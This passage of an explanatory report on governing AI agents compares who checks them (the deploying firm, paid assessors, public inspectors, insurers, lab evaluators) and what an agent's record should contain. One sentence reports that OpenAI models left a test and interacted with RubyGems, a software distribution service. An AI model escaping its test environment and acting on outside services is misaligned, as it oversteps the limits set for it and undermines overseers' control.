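Industry-led standards draw on people who run agents, but those people also have to follow the standards and may prefer requirements their companies already meet. Hsu and colleagues argue that sponsorship by MLCommons, a non-profit, reduces commercial conflicts of interest. Some conflicts remain, since one of the draft's authors works for Zendesk, which sells customer-service agents. Giving customers, insurers and public inspectors seats on the body that writes the standard would help, provided someone pays for their time.

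### Who checks, who pays and what they can stop

A good standard achieves little if nobody can find out whether organisations follow it. The available checkers differ in what they can see and in their power to act:

| Who checks | Who pays | What the checker can see | What the checker can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | The organisation | Everything it records | Any of its agents, though stopping them costs it money |
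| A paid independent assessor | Usually the organisation | What the contract allows | Nothing directly, but it can refuse to sign |
| A public inspector | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | What the law lets it demand | Sale or use, if the law gives it that power |
| An insurer | The organisation, through its premium | The application, and whatever the policy lets it inspect | Nothing directly, but it can refuse cover or raise the price |
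| An evaluator inside an AI laboratory | The laboratory or an outside funder | Unreleased models and internal records, as agreed | Usually nothing, but it can warn staff and perhaps the public |

Self-declaration is cheap enough to cover every agent, and it is probably sufficient for one that only drafts internal summaries. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 adds an outside check to self-declaration. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

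Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires yearly audits from 2028. Like yearly validation in finance, yearly audits are too infrequent to cover every model update, so they are better suited to checking an organisation's procedures than its agents. For example, an auditor can check whether the organisation retested its agents after each change, which may be more useful than testing one version thoroughly.

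Paid assessors also depend on clients who can hire someone more lenient next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI agent is harder than measuring pollution, but the incentives are similar, and an audit law could copy all three changes. A public registry of auditors, as in California, could help administer them, but it would do little about lenient auditors if it only listed names.

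Public inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of those they inspect. Since August the EU's AI Office has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall an advanced model, according to Soares. These powers are strong but crude for governing agents, because withdrawing a model would stop the well-tested agents built on it along with the bad ones. Experts also disagree about whether the powers cover a model that is still being tested before it goes on the market. Inspectors also need to know about incidents, and Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the EU's AI Act on one in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

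The number of agents is a further obstacle. An inspector who needs two weeks for each agent can examine about 25 a year. BNY has 20,000 employees building agents, and if each built one, inspecting them all once a year would take 800 inspectors. Random sampling takes much less work. If inspectors check 59 randomly chosen declarations and find them all accurate, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the bank's declarations are false. These checks would take one inspector a little over two years, or a team of ten about three months.

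Insurers have a reason to look closely because their own money is at risk. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. For AI agents, test results could similarly affect premiums. In the refund agent's loss budget, extending the test from 2,000 clean trials to 10,000 cut the expected loss at the upper bound by $2,400 a day, or about $876,000 a year. An insurer could pass on part of that reduction through a lower premium.

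However, an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover, which may not include losses to customers who give up after a wrongful refusal. Insurers also rely on few policyholders making claims at the same time. If a thousand retailers rent the same model, one bad update could bring a thousand claims in a week. An insurer might respond by excluding model updates from cover, which would leave the retailers uninsured for one of their largest risks.

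External evaluators who work inside laboratories, such as Apollo Research at OpenAI, can see models before customers do. If dangerous behaviour arises early in development, they may be the only outsiders who could notice it in time. But their access depends on the laboratory, and after years of working beside its staff they may become reluctant to embarrass them. They also can't see what a retailer later does with the model, so the retailer still has to test its own deployment.

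An agent that can do irreversible harm therefore needs more than one kind of check. The deploying organisation would run most of the tests, an assessor it didn't choose would repeat a sample, and a public body would have the power to stop the agent if the declaration proved false. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend independent external auditors, but they are voluntary and can't give a public body that power.

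### What the proposals agree on, and what is still open

Proposals for governing agents use different vocabularies but overlap a good deal. Between them they would have an organisation record roughly the following:

| Entry | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|
| Identity and owner | The model version, tools and permissions; the head of customer service is responsible |
| Autonomy and conditions | Settles claims without approval, for website orders under $50 within 30 days of delivery |
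| Enforced limits | The payment key rejects any refund above $50 |
| Record of actions | A log of every lookup, message and payment, which the agent can't alter |
| Stopping and fallback | Staff can revoke the key, and open claims then go to workers |
| Evidence | 2,000 trials without a wrong payment, which the retailer ran itself |
| Expiry | One month, or any change of model, tools or cap |

No single proposal contains the whole list. Hsu and colleagues come closest, and would add the floors, known problems and a statement of what the claim excludes. Singapore's SAFR framework and NIST's identity principles both call for registered agents and tamper-evident logs. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would become invalid after certain changes.

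The number of test runs a standard should require is still undecided, but it doesn't have to be the same for every agent. The standard could set the confidence level at 95% and require each organisation to publish its number of trials, its failures and the resulting upper bound. The loss budget would then determine how many trials each agent needs, and a careless organisation couldn't use a national minimum to justify too little testing. Organisations would still have to agree on what counts as a failure and as an independent trial, because otherwise two identical bounds could mean different things.

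Assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules are also unsettled, as is whether they would work on site or receive copies of the evidence. Exams and years of experience are the usual qualifications, but a practical test might be better. A standards body could give each candidate an agent with known faults, such as a payment cap that is documented but not enforced, and count how many the candidate finds.

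The proposals also leave open which changes require a full retest and how much of the record an organisation can keep private. Customers need enough detail to check the claim, but if a retailer published the list of frauds it tested against, fraudsters could work out which ones it hadn't tested.
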